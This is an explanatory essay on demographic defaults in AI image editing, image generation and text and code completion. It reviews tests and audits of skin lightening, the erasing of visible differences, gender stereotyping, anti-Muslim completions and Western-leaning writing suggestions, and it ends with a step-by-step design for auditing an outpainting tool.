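In October 2026 BBC Wales gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences, such as scars, birthmarks and skin conditions, and told each tool to "make this person normal". Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences in the first test and left clothing and hair unchanged. Claude and Meta AI refused, stressing identity and representation. Gemini then refused to edit a second photograph, while ChatGPT and Grok complied again.

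The same article describes the case of Rhiannon Morgan, a 30-year-old from Bridgend in Wales. Morgan has epidermolytic ichthyosis, a rare genetic condition that makes her skin grow too quickly and blister easily. A picture of her in a workplace newsletter showed smooth skin, without the redness or the hard skin on her hands. Someone had reportedly used AI only to rearrange the images. Canva, the design company, said that it "does not automatically retouch photos" and was looking into the case. If a layout tool did smooth her skin, this would be a clearer example of a default than anything in the BBC test, because nobody had asked for any change to Morgan's appearance. But the cause is still unknown, and an ordinary retouching filter or a person could have produced the same picture.

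SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes a Guardian test of a different alteration, published on 1 October 2026. The reporter Johana Bhuiyan gave four assistants an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove it. ChatGPT and Grok did so. Gemini refused, saying that it could not remove head coverings from pictures of people without their consent, but when Bhuiyan asked it to make the woman look more "western", it produced a picture with her hair uncovered. *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* (Young, 2026) reports the same result for Gemini. Claude also refused, but it does not generate or edit images, so its refusals in this test and the BBC test are not evidence of how it would fill in a face.

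ChatGPT and Grok followed the user's instructions, so their results belong with the bikinis that users requested in the Grok scandal. Only the "western" picture involved a choice by the model. Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* describes tests in which AI tools removed the hijab, although the users had not asked for that and could not choose to keep it. According to Practice Source, Mahwish Moazzam says that other researchers and journalists could easily repeat such a test because the apps are public. Anyone who does so should record the exact prompts. An app may add its own instructions to the user's photo, and a hidden request for a "corporate" look would make these cases resemble Rona Wang's.

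### What "professional", "normal" and "western" ask for

A photographer asked for a professional portrait chooses the light and the background and may suggest a jacket, and the customer doesn't need to say that her eyes should stay brown. An image model learns the word "professional" from captioned pictures, in which lighting, jackets and faces appear together. If most of the training pictures captioned "professional headshot" show white people, the word makes white features more probable along with the jacket, and guidance can exaggerate both. The word therefore leaves open both what a professional picture looks like and which parts of the existing picture it applies to.

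The word "normal" leaves less open to interpretation. Someone who types "make this person normal" under a photograph of a scarred face has already judged the face abnormal, and an ordinary portrait contains little else the word could refer to, so removing the scar is probably the correct reading of the request. The same is true of the person who uploaded a photo of Katie Piper, a television presenter who survived an acid attack in 2008, and asked Grok to "fix her face". The bias in these cases comes largely from the user, but the models still had to infer what counted as abnormal, and three of them changed the visible difference without changing the hair or clothes.

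Two further tests would separate the model's effect on the edits from the effect of the user's wording. The first would use the same photographs with a request unrelated to the face, such as a plainer background. If the scars still disappeared, the wording could not be the cause. The second would keep the word "normal" but use photographs of people without visible differences. If the tools then made noses narrower or skin lighter, this would show what the models associate with normality when the picture has no obvious feature to change.

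"Western" falls between these cases. The user wanted the woman to look different, but plenty of women in Western countries wear a hijab, and Gemini could have changed her coat or the street behind her. Instead, it associated being Western with uncovered hair. How strong an association this shows depends on whether Bhuiyan typed "western" in the same conversation as the refused request. If she did, Gemini had good evidence that she wanted the hijab removed. In a fresh conversation, it would have had only the word and the picture. Either way, Gemini refused to remove the hijab when asked directly but removed it in response to a vaguer word.

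Smith's dog is at the other end of the range, since nothing about a dog implies a different face. Requests like this are the best evidence of a default in editing, especially when a tester uses the same request on pictures of many people who differ in race, gender and age.

### Audits of portrait editing

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) built an early test on this principle, BiasPainter, in *New Job, New Gender?*. They collected 54 photographs, three for every combination of three races (white, Black and East Asian), two genders and three age groups. Ten annotators rated the words for the prompts so that the researchers could drop any that implied a race, gender or age. Six image models then edited each photograph with 228 prompts, such as "a person who is a lawyer" or "a person with a book". Software compared each model's 12,312 results with the original photographs.

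The models, all now old, included Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. Many changed people's gender to match a job. Scores run from −1, for words that turned women into men, to +1, for words that turned men into women. "Nurse" scored 1.0 in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and "CEO" scored −1.0 in Stable Diffusion XL.

These scores are probably less reliable than the size of the study suggests. According to the paper, a word's score is the average over all its edited images. But half of the 54 people were already women, so the average for changing men into women could never exceed 0.5. The gender scores that the paper lists for individual words are also all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that each is based on nine photographs.

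InstructPix2Pix, a model built for editing by instruction, lightened people's skin for "banker" and "CEO" and darkened it for "fisherman" and "taxi driver". The taxi-driver edits darkened faces by an average of about 32 grey levels, slightly more than the average difference between the Black and white people in the original photographs. InstructPix2Pix's changes fit a stereotype about who does which job, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 darkened faces for "doctor", which does not. BiasPainter measures the brightness of the face, so its results don't distinguish darker skin from dimmer light. The largest darkening in the published list, for "bartender", may partly reflect the dim lighting in bars.

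The models also changed how old people looked. Stable Diffusion 1.5 made people look about 31 years older when it turned them into artists, and Midjourney made them look about 13 years younger when it turned them into lawyers.

InstructPix2Pix and DALL-E 2 changed gender much less often than the other four models. Some of the gender changes may therefore have come from how much of the original photograph a model redrew, rather than from what it associated with the word.

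Image editors have improved a great deal since then. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested three recent ones with public weights: FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit. They used 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups. Each editor applied 20 prompts to every portrait, producing 5,040 edited pictures in total. Ten prompts named a role, such as a senior executive or a cleaner, and ten described a vulnerability or a situation, such as using a wheelchair or standing near a priority seating sign. None mentioned race, skin tone or gender.

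Two AI vision models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, compared each result with the original and rated the skin as lighter in 62% to 71% of the edits, depending on the editor. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. Changes of apparent race were much rarer. The table gives the percentage of edits that the models rated as showing at least some change in racial features.

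| Person in the original | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 8.8 | 14.2 | 18.5 |
| Latino | 14.2 | 11.7 | 15.1 |
| Middle Eastern | 12.1 | 10.0 | 17.9 |
| Black | 6.7 | 15.1 | 16.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 15.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| East Asian | 5.4 | 1.7 | 9.6 |
| White | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

What happened to Rona Wang in 2023 still happens, though in a minority of edits. A figure near zero in the row for white people doesn't mean that the editors left white people's faces unchanged, because a white face that drifts towards a more typical white face has not changed race. Each row also covers only 12 people, so one unusual photograph accounts for a twelfth of the row's edits.

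The judges saw lighter skin in 44% of white people's pictures too, so part of the lightening is probably general brightening, such as studio light for an executive. If the editors only pulled every face towards one typical skin tone, they would have darkened the palest people. The rate was about 30 percentage points higher for Indian and Black people, and that difference looks more like a demographic default, although very pale skin also has less room to get lighter.

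Human raters reported less skin lightening than the AI judges did. Thirty people rated a sample of 500 edited pictures, with three raters per picture, on a scale where 3 means no change in skin tone and 4 means slightly lighter. Their averages for the three editors were between 3.18 and 3.22, while the AI judges' averages for the same pictures were between 3.46 and 3.64. The human scores still differed significantly by race, and the human ratings of racial change were close to the AI judges'. The racial disparity therefore seems real, but the headline figure of 62% to 71% depends heavily on the AI judges' reports of small changes, which may have been mistaken.

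In a side experiment in the audit with 50 sentences about jobs, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-Edit gave people the stereotypical gender 84% and 86% of the time. This is the audit's most striking result on gender but also its weakest, because most of the sentences contain a pronoun. Given "The lawyer hired the assistant because he needed help with cases," an editor that draws a male lawyer may simply have read the sentence correctly. In the main experiment, where the prompts contained no such clues, average gender change was small. Average age change was close to zero for every editor, even though one prompt asked for people as they would look 30 years later. The other prompts may therefore have made people slightly younger.

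Seo and colleagues also added a description of the person's own features to each prompt, for example "deep brown skin with warm undertones". The photograph already shows these features, so if the description helps, the editor must have been not making full use of the photograph. Seo and colleagues report that on FLUX.2-dev the descriptions lowered the race-change score by 1.48 points for Black people and 0.06 for white people. The reported numbers are inconsistent, though. Before the descriptions, the editor's average score was 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so it could fall by at most 0.62, but the reductions listed for the seven similarly sized groups average 0.87. The human raters also saw less identity change with the descriptions, so the direction of the effect is probably right even if the sizes are wrong.

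Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the audit doesn't identify the cause of the drift. Training data could cause it, and so could preference tuning, since some reward models gave higher scores to pictures whose subjects had turned white. Neither BiasPainter nor this audit set out to include people with scars or skin conditions, so the only evidence on visible difference is the BBC's handful of pictures and cases like Morgan's.

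### People invented from text alone

A text-to-image generator has no original face to preserve, so its output shows more directly whom it draws by default. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two commercial models, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, on four prompts that most people would treat as interchangeable: "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Each model generated 1,600 pictures, 400 per prompt. Software classified 96% of the people in Gemini's pictures and 97% of those in GPT's as white. It found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's pictures.

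The two models had opposite gender defaults. Gemini drew women 94% of the time, and GPT drew men 71% of the time. GPT's default depended on the noun. It drew "a human being" as male in 99% of pictures but "someone" as female in 73%. The average apparent age was 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT, and old people and children hardly appeared.

The racial figures depend on how the software classes people as white. Balestri also measured skin colour on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 for the lightest skin to 10 for the darkest. Gemini's pictures of "a person" averaged about 5, although the software had classed nearly all of the people in them as white. Balestri points out that warm lighting and make-up can darken a measurement, but the software may also have classed some people of mixed or ambiguous appearance as white. The people in GPT's pictures were paler, at around 3.5, and their skin colour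 varied less.

These results don't fully fit the idea that image models learn a single default person from the internet, the light-skinned Western man of Ghosh and Caliskan's title. Gemini's default was a young woman. In early 2024, after Google had tried to make its pictures more diverse, its Gemini image generator drew people of colour in German uniforms from the Second World War. Defaults can therefore differ between competing models and between versions of the same model, and developers can overcorrect them.

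Models differ in how often they picture workers as men. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, Contreras (2025) asked 13 commercial models to make one picture for each of 75 prompts that described someone at work without stating a gender. The table compares the share of men in the 965 pictures with the average share of men in those jobs.

| Type of job | US workers | Workers worldwide | Generated pictures |
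|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 84.5% | 93.0% |
| Not strongly stereotyped | 49.8% | 52.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 19.7% | 22.5% |

Contreras concludes that the models amplify stereotypes in both directions, and writes that they drew 5.61 percentage points fewer men in stereotypically female jobs than in the US figures. But the paper's own averages show about that many more men. Men are over-represented in all three job categories, most of all in jobs with no strong stereotype, where the gap is 18.5 points. The pattern therefore looks more like ordinary stereotypes combined with a default to men than a general exaggeration of stereotypes.

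Individual models depart from this pattern. Runway's Gen-4 drew men in 47% of its pictures, the lowest share of the 13 models, but that nearly even total combines 96% for stereotypically male jobs with 4% for stereotypically female ones. Amazon's Nova Canvas drew men in 64% of its pictures of stereotypically male jobs and 37.5% of those of stereotypically female ones, which is closer to parity than the American workforce. Contreras found no significant difference between the two Nova Canvas figures, but each is based on about 25 pictures, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Contreras suspects that Nova Canvas's results come from rules that rewrite prompts or filter pictures, which is plausible but untested.

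Contreras's company, Aymara, makes the software that wrote the prompts and scored the pictures. A human rater agreed with the software about gender in 135 of 140 cases, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain the main results.

### When the typical person is what users want

Comparing pictures with the workforce or with an even split assumes that they ought to match that benchmark. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, asked 719 Americans, who matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity, what the pictures should show. The participants first estimated how many out of ten people in each of six categories, including CEOs, nurses and thieves, were men or women. Nine unrelated questions, such as how many people suffer from depression, hid the study's purpose. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated pictures of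 ten people from one category, ranging from no women to ten, and judged which mix was appropriate.

Participants preferred pictures that matched their beliefs about the world. In every category, the average preferred mix differed significantly from an even split, always in the direction of the participants' own estimates. In three of the six categories, the preferred and estimated mixes did not differ significantly. The pattern held for men and women, for people with more and less sexist attitudes, and for pictures of nurses and thieves as well as CEOs.

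This is a good reason not to treat every typical fill as a failure. Someone who asks for a picture of ten firefighters and gets mostly men may have received what they wanted. However, the participants gave their estimates first, so they may have felt some pressure to be consistent, despite the decoy questions. Richter and colleagues also say that users' preferences don't settle what is ethically appropriate. Still, the study provides direct evidence of what users want, which most of the audits lack.

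A preference for realistic proportions doesn't justify the tools as they are, because many of these models don't sample in proportion. Americans who want pictures to reflect reality would presumably object to a generator that makes 99% of people male, or to one that draws men in two thirds of the jobs that men and women hold about equally. The study also asked about groups of ten, and proportions don't settle whom to draw when a user needs a single person, such as the doctor in the clinic's leaflet. The participants judged only gender, so the results may not carry over to race, age or disability.

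Matching real proportions is not an adequate defense when the picture shows a particular person. Suppose a tool edits portraits of ten CEOs, nine men and one woman, and turns the woman into a man and one of the men into a woman. The edited portraits still show nine men and one woman, but two people have the wrong gender. This error can't occur in a set of invented people, because none of them depicts a real person.

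Probability theory supports the same distinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the professional portraits in a training set show white people and 10% show East Asian people, and that the face in a user's photograph is a thousand times as likely if the person is East Asian as if the person is white. The probability that the person is East Asian is then about 99%. An accurate model would therefore keep Rona Wang's features even if its training data were badly skewed. Whatever the right proportion of white people on LinkedIn, an editor that replaces her features has failed to use the photograph, or has failed to treat her face as something she wanted to keep.

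Completing a real person's picture is harder than editing it, because part of the person is missing. If someone cropped Morgan's photograph above the wrists and asked a tool to extend it, the tool would have to generate her hands without a picture of them. Her face might show signs of a skin condition. If it didn't, smooth hands would be the most accurate guess about a stranger but still wrong for her.

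## Defaults in text and code completion

A half-written sentence leaves a gap much as a crop does, but the writer usually sees what a tool proposes before it becomes part of the text. Language models produce these proposals by *next-token prediction*. In training, the model receives the start of a passage and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. To complete a text, the tool picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. The probability of a whole completion is the product of the steps:

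p(completion | context) = p(token 1 | context) × p(token 2 | context, token 1) × …

After "The woman worked as", grammar nearly settles the next word, which will usually be "a" or "an", but leaves the job open. A tool that always picks the most likely next word can miss the most likely job. In an invented example, "an" has a probability of 40%, three quarters of which belongs to "an engineer", while "a" has 60%, spread over many jobs with at most 10% each. The tool will write "a" and can then no longer write "engineer", although that was the most likely job at 30%.

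Programmers often need code in the middle of a file, with more code below the cursor. *Fill-in-the-middle training* teaches models to write it using the same prediction task. The training program cuts a document into three pieces, moves the middle piece to the end, and marks where each piece begins. The model then predicts the middle one token at a time, with the text from before and after it already in view. Suppose the line above the cursor starts a function that averages a list of numbers, and the line below returns "total" divided by "count". The missing lines have to define both of those names, but the surrounding code doesn't determine whether they use a loop or a built-in sum, or what should happen if the list is empty. The model fills in those details with its defaults.

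### Stems about groups of people

Researchers audited early language models by running the same sentence stem many times and changing only the group it mentioned. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) used five stems about jobs ("worked as", "earned money by") and five about respect ("was known for", "was described as"). They paired the stems with six subjects: a woman, a man, and a Black, a White, a gay and a straight person. For each subject and each type of stem, they collected 500 completions from the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2. In examples from a larger version, the woman worked as "a prostitute under the name of Hariya" and the man as "a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart".

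A classifier then judged whether each sentence would make readers think well or badly of the person. Black and gay people scored worse than White and straight people with both types of stem. Women scored worse than men in the sentences about jobs but better in those about respect, so an audit with only one type of stem would have been misleading. The classifier had learned from only 212 sentences and was right about 79% of the time on a test of 30, so it is unreliable for small differences.

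In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave GPT-3 the prompt "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. The prompt sounds like the start of a joke, but 66 of the completions contained violent words or phrases. The share was 13% to 15% when the prompt mentioned Christians instead. The weapons and settings varied, so GPT-3 wasn't just repeating a few memorised headlines.

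Abid and colleagues found that putting a short positive sentence before the stem, such as "Muslims are hard-working", helped only partly. Across 50 positive adjectives, the share of violent completions fell from 66% to 46%. In a further run with the six most effective adjectives, it fell to 20%, still above the figure for Christians with no added sentence. "Calm" made no significant difference, although it directly contradicts the stereotype. "Luxurious" worked better because it shifted many of the completions to money and expensive meals.

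The 66% figure probably overstates how often GPT-3 portrayed Muslims as violent. The researchers counted keywords, including partial matches, and their list contained "shot" and "ax", so the rule, taken literally, would count "two shots of vodka" or "relaxed" as violence. It would also count stories in which the Muslims were the victims. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) reports that, in a later set of completions, 27% of the violent ones did not show the people in the prompt as the perpetrators. But neither problem explains why the rate for Muslims was more than four times the rate for Christians.

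Wyer and Black's *Algorithmic bias* (2025) describes a much larger audit. It used five openings, such as "Women can", "Women should not" and "Why are women so", each repeated with "men" and "people". Three versions of GPT-3, from February 2021 to April 2022, completed each of the 15 prompts 2,000 times, and software grouped the resulting 90,000 texts by topic. The most frequent topic for women was rape and sexualised violence, followed by abortion. The leading topics for men were God and superheroes, and the main topic for people was rudeness. Sexualised violence did not appear among the topics for men or people.

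The ranking doesn't measure how often GPT-3 wrote about rape. The top two topics for women made up 24% of the texts in the 15 most frequent topics, but many texts may have fallen outside those 15. "Why are women so" and "Why are men so" both invite a complaint, but the prompt about men did not lead to the same subject.

### Later tests of tuned models

OpenAI's InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 tuned on human ratings, partly to reduce offensive output. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* reports 600 runs of it on the "walked into a" stem, with one or two Muslims, Christians or Hindus as the subject. About 3% of the completions for Muslims showed them committing violent crimes, compared with none for the other two groups. This count is stricter than the one behind the 66% figure, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

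*Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) replaced the word "Muslim" with made-up names combining common Muslim first and last names, and did the same for other religions. The names raised the rate of violent completions several-fold, and the rate was highest for Muslim names. Tuning had apparently weakened the link between violence and the religious label much more than the link with the names.

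ChatGPT, the next model they tested, showed a much stronger bias than InstructGPT when the stem named the religion, although the rate was still below the original GPT-3's. The paper is inconsistent about the results for prompts that used names. Its abstract reports a stronger bias with both kinds of prompt, but its results section describes the rate with names as comparable to InstructGPT's. In Wyer and Black's audit, an automatic measure of toxic language also rose for women over the three GPT-3 versions, while it fell for men. Tuning can reduce an offensive default, but neither study supports assuming that each new version will be better than the last.

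### Suggestions inside someone else's sentence

People are more likely to encounter text defaults in suggestions for finishing an email than by typing a prompt such as "Two Muslims walked into a". In 2018, Google introduced Smart Compose, which offers such suggestions in Gmail. Reuters reported that November that Google had stopped the tool from suggesting gendered pronouns after a Google researcher typed "I am meeting an investor next week" and it offered "Do you want to meet him?" According to Google, the ban affected fewer than 1% of the cases in which Smart Compose would have made a suggestion.

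The ban on gendered pronouns avoids the default by leaving the gap unfilled, which an image tool that must fill a strip of canvas can't do. The ban also blocks correct and useful suggestions, such as "her" when an earlier mention of "my sister" makes the pronoun clear. Because it only covers pronouns, the tool could still suggest different verbs or job titles after a woman's name than after a man's, much as InstructGPT treated Muslim names differently from the word "Muslim".

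Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested how AI suggestions affect people's writing. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in one country their whole lives. Each person wrote at least 50 words in English on each of four topics: a favourite food, a favourite public figure, a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Whenever they paused, 65 randomly chosen participants (36 Indians and 29 Americans) received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. GPT-4o was given the topic but not the writer's country.

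The model's opening suggestions were heavily Western. The first food it offered was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The first public figure it suggested to Indian participants was never the one they ended up writing about. The suggestions did adapt when the text already pointed to India. For the email, one of the most common suggestions was "finds you well", the kind of stock phrase that raters' typicality bias would favour.

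Participants accepted only 1,476 of 12,015 suggestions (12.3%) and dismissed more than two thirds of the rest within half a second, mostly by continuing to type. They accepted more towards the end of a text (15.9%) than at the start (9.2%), perhaps because the tool had more context by then. Even so, accepted suggestions made up 53% of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one. Indians altered or deleted at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of their tasks, and Americans in 59.4%. Agarwal and colleagues report this gap as highly significant, but they based the calculation on 100 random resamples of the same tasks, so the significance level partly depends on how many resamples they drew.

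To see whether the two groups' writing converged, the researchers turned each essay into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then compared Indian with American essays on the same topic. Average similarity was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell which country an essay came from. With suggestions, its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5% overall, and from 82.9% to 60% on the emails, where always guessing the larger group would have scored about 55%. The emails contain few references to national foods or festivals, so the suggestions seem to have changed phrasing as well as subject matter.

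The evidence that the movement was towards *Western* writing is weaker. Indians who had suggestions wrote essays closer to unassisted American essays than Indians without suggestions did, with an effect size of 0.22. Suggestions also brought Americans' essays closer to unassisted Indian essays, with an effect size of 0.12. So both groups moved towards a common style, and the Indians moved somewhat further. The tests also treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent observations, although only 118 people wrote the essays, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

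Suggestions changed people's choice of topic less than the way they wrote about it. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 without them, but the share who chose Christmas hardly changed (12.5% without suggestions, 13.9% with them). The difference is subtler in the paper's examples about Diwali, where one participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, and another with suggestions wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Because different people wrote these two essays, they illustrate the pattern but don't prove it.

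Suggestions also helped Indian participants finish a task 35% faster and Americans 30% faster. An Indian participant may have been happy to send a leave request that sounded American, but the experiment didn't measure that.

### When a familiar phrase beats an instruction

In these experiments the writer gave the model no instruction about the content. The *memo trap* tests how a model responds when there is an instruction. A typical item is 'Write a quote that ends in the word "heavy": Absence makes the heart grow'. The correct next word is "heavy", but the saying ends in "fonder". A model that writes "fonder" shows prompt neglect, probably because its prior for the familiar saying outweighs the instruction.

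McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, included the memo trap among 11 tasks on which larger models tended to do worse. The task has 936 items, and people agreed with the intended answer in every item they checked. The testers compared the probabilities a model gave to the two endings. Accuracy fell steadily with size in most model families, and GPT-4 scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) suggests this happens because giving a model the start of a memorised passage makes it more likely to produce the rest, and larger models memorise more.

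The test is slightly unfair, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, because a model could begin with "fonder" and still obey, for example with "fonder, but the suitcase heavy". A related task in the same collection avoids this flaw by asking the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including a mistake such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models tended to correct the mistake. Two families of models that their developers had tuned on human ratings showed this tendency more strongly, even though such tuning is supposed to improve instruction-following. An editor that smooths a scar nobody mentioned makes the same sort of unrequested correction.

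Researchers still use the memo trap. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) includes it among the benchmarks for four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In the main experiments, a passage similarly contradicts a fact the model has learned, for example by giving Lyon as the capital of France. On one set of such questions, Llama 3.1 answered from the passage 49% of the time and from memory 34% of the time. With stronger contradicting context, it answered from the passage up to 74% of the time. Lou and colleagues could also shift the answers toward the passage or toward memory by adjusting the model's internal activity along a single direction. The learned answer and the supplied one therefore seem to compete inside the model, and the information needed to follow the passage is often present even when the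 model answers from memory.

Mensa, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models in *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose*. They gave 13 models from around 2025 the beginnings of 100 Italian proverbs, each with four invented endings and the option "None of the other answers", which was always correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models, with and without the true ending among the choices.

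| Model | True ending offered | True ending missing |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 98 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 64 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 100 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 99 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94 | 46 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75 | 6 |

The most common mistake for most models was choosing an ending with the same literal meaning as the real one. For "Actions speak louder than words", such an ending would be "at higher volume compared to speech". Some of these answers may be attempts to be helpful, since people who write multiple-choice questions usually include something close to the right answer. But the models were told to complete the proverb *exactly*, and were told that the options contained no typing errors.

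*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in models from early 2026. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The trick is that Friday is the horse. In the altered version the cowboy leaves on Monday, so there is no trick. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered 30 such pairs ten times each. They got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones, and nine in ten of their mistakes on the altered ones involved an inventive explanation that the question didn't need. A hundred people did the opposite, getting 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions right. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong.

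Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the other eight, so the weakness varies among current models. The researchers also ran the riddles without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, and the Italian results suggest that reasoning helps a good deal. But *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that Claude models became less accurate on simple counting questions padded with irrelevant mathematics as they reasoned for longer, while o3 stayed nearly perfect. An autocomplete tool that must respond within half a second also has little time for reasoning.

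### Default languages, libraries and unstated requirements

People often ask for a program without naming a programming language. Twist, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Love Python*, gave eight models coding problems that any common language could solve, and the models used Python 90% to 97% of the time. That may suit most users, since Python is popular and easy to read. The models also used Python 58% of the time when setting up new projects for which it was a poor fit. In 83% of the set-up tasks, the language a model used contradicted its own recommendations. They favoured well-established libraries too, which makes it harder for newer ones to find users.

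The default matters most at the start of a project. In an existing Rust file, the surrounding code settles the language, and a library the file already loads is strong evidence for using it again. An empty file provides no such evidence, and once written, it becomes the context for everything that follows. If a programmer accepts Python without thinking about it on the first day, later completions will also be in Python and will fit the existing code well.

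A request can leave out many things besides the language and library. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt doesn't mention. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt included only ten of them. Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and o3-mini answered the prompts, and scripts or AI judges checked the answers against all 20 requirements.

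In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 in the worst case. Models reached the 98% rate for 70.7% of unstated formatting requirements, but for only 22.9% of those that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. A summary at the top is a good default because it suits almost any answer, but a typical answer is likely to lack a weather warning, which is useful only to some travellers.

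The 41.1% figure may be too high because of how the requirements were chosen. GPT-4o proposed many of them, by thinking of ways a system could fail or by reviewing other models' mistakes, and the researchers kept any that at least one of three people considered important. A list made this way could be biased towards things that language models already tend to do. The list also only approximates what developers might want, since no developer had asked for these particular products.

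The successful guesses were fragile. Rewording the rest of the prompt changed how often a model met unstated requirements, by more than twice as much as for stated ones. When developers updated GPT-4o or Llama, 5.9% of unstated requirements became more than 20% less likely to be met, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim, a change that would have come without warning for developers who had never asked for skimmable answers because they always got them.

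Stating every requirement is only a partial solution, because models meet requirements less often when a prompt contains many. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted with each other, but others were met less often for no obvious reason. Yang and colleagues got better results from a program that searched for the requirements worth stating and left out those the model met anyway. This shortens the prompt but relies on defaults that may change in the model's next version. A tool could also ask the user a clarifying question, though this would interrupt them.

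### What a writer can see and reject

Text and image models have similar defaults. GPT-2 gave women and men different jobs after the same sentence opening, and iGPT gave them different clothes when completing images cropped at the same point. In both media, specific evidence in the context can correct a default, but a vague positive word often isn't enough. GPT-4o suggested Indian content once the text mentioned something Indian, but adding "calm" to the prompt did little to improve GPT-3's stories about Muslims.

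A bad fill is much easier to correct in text than in an image. A ten-word suggestion takes a second or two to read, and the writer can keep three of the words and change the rest. A user who likes the background of an extended photo but not the blouse has to select the blouse and try again, and the new fill may have a different problem. The writer also knows what they meant to write, whereas the employee at Upscale Conf had only the square crop, so she had nothing to compare the new blouse with.

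Even so, participants in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment rejected seven out of eight suggestions and still ended up with essays in which roughly half the words were GPT-4o's. People can easily reject a wrong suggestion, such as Christmas for someone who wants to write about Diwali. They have less reason to reject a merely typical phrase like "joyous celebrations", which is true enough to keep. The suggestion may also change what the writer wants to say. Anyone with Laraki's original photo could identify the tool's error, because the real blouse hadn't changed. But if a writer reads "sushi" and decides that sushi will do, there is no original sentence to compare with the result, and the accepted suggestion would look like a success.

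The advantage of seeing each suggestion also depends on someone reading it. A person chatting with a model can try again until an answer is good enough. But when a developer writes a single prompt for a travel assistant that will answer thousands of people, nobody at the company reads each reply before it goes out. If the assistant leaves out a visa requirement, the first person to notice may be a traveller at the border.

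## How to audit what a model fills in

A developer who can't read every completion can still audit a tool by running it many times under controlled conditions and counting the results. The design below tests whether an outpainting tool gives women more revealing clothes than men, a question that Crikey's test raised but couldn't settle. With small changes, it would also work for skin tone or apparent age.

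### An outpainting audit, step by step

1. Photograph matched volunteers. Men and women stand before the same plain wall, at the same distance from the camera, in the same grey T-shirt and jeans. They state their own gender and race, and they agree to what the tool may do to their pictures. Each photograph shows the whole person, so the tester knows what the crop removed. A second set, in the volunteers' own work clothes, comes closer to what users upload.
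2. Crop every photograph at several heights, such as the chin, the middle of the chest and the waist. The results then show how the fill changes as the tool sees more of the clothes.
3. Leave the prompt blank. Even "a woman" would add the model's associations with that word to whatever it makes of the pixels.
4. Fix the size of the extension, the software version and the guidance, if the tool exposes it. Where the tool allows, reuse the same list of random seeds (the numbers that determine the starting noise) for every photograph.
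5. Run each crop with many seeds and keep every fill. If the tool offers three at a time, all three count. Refusals count too.
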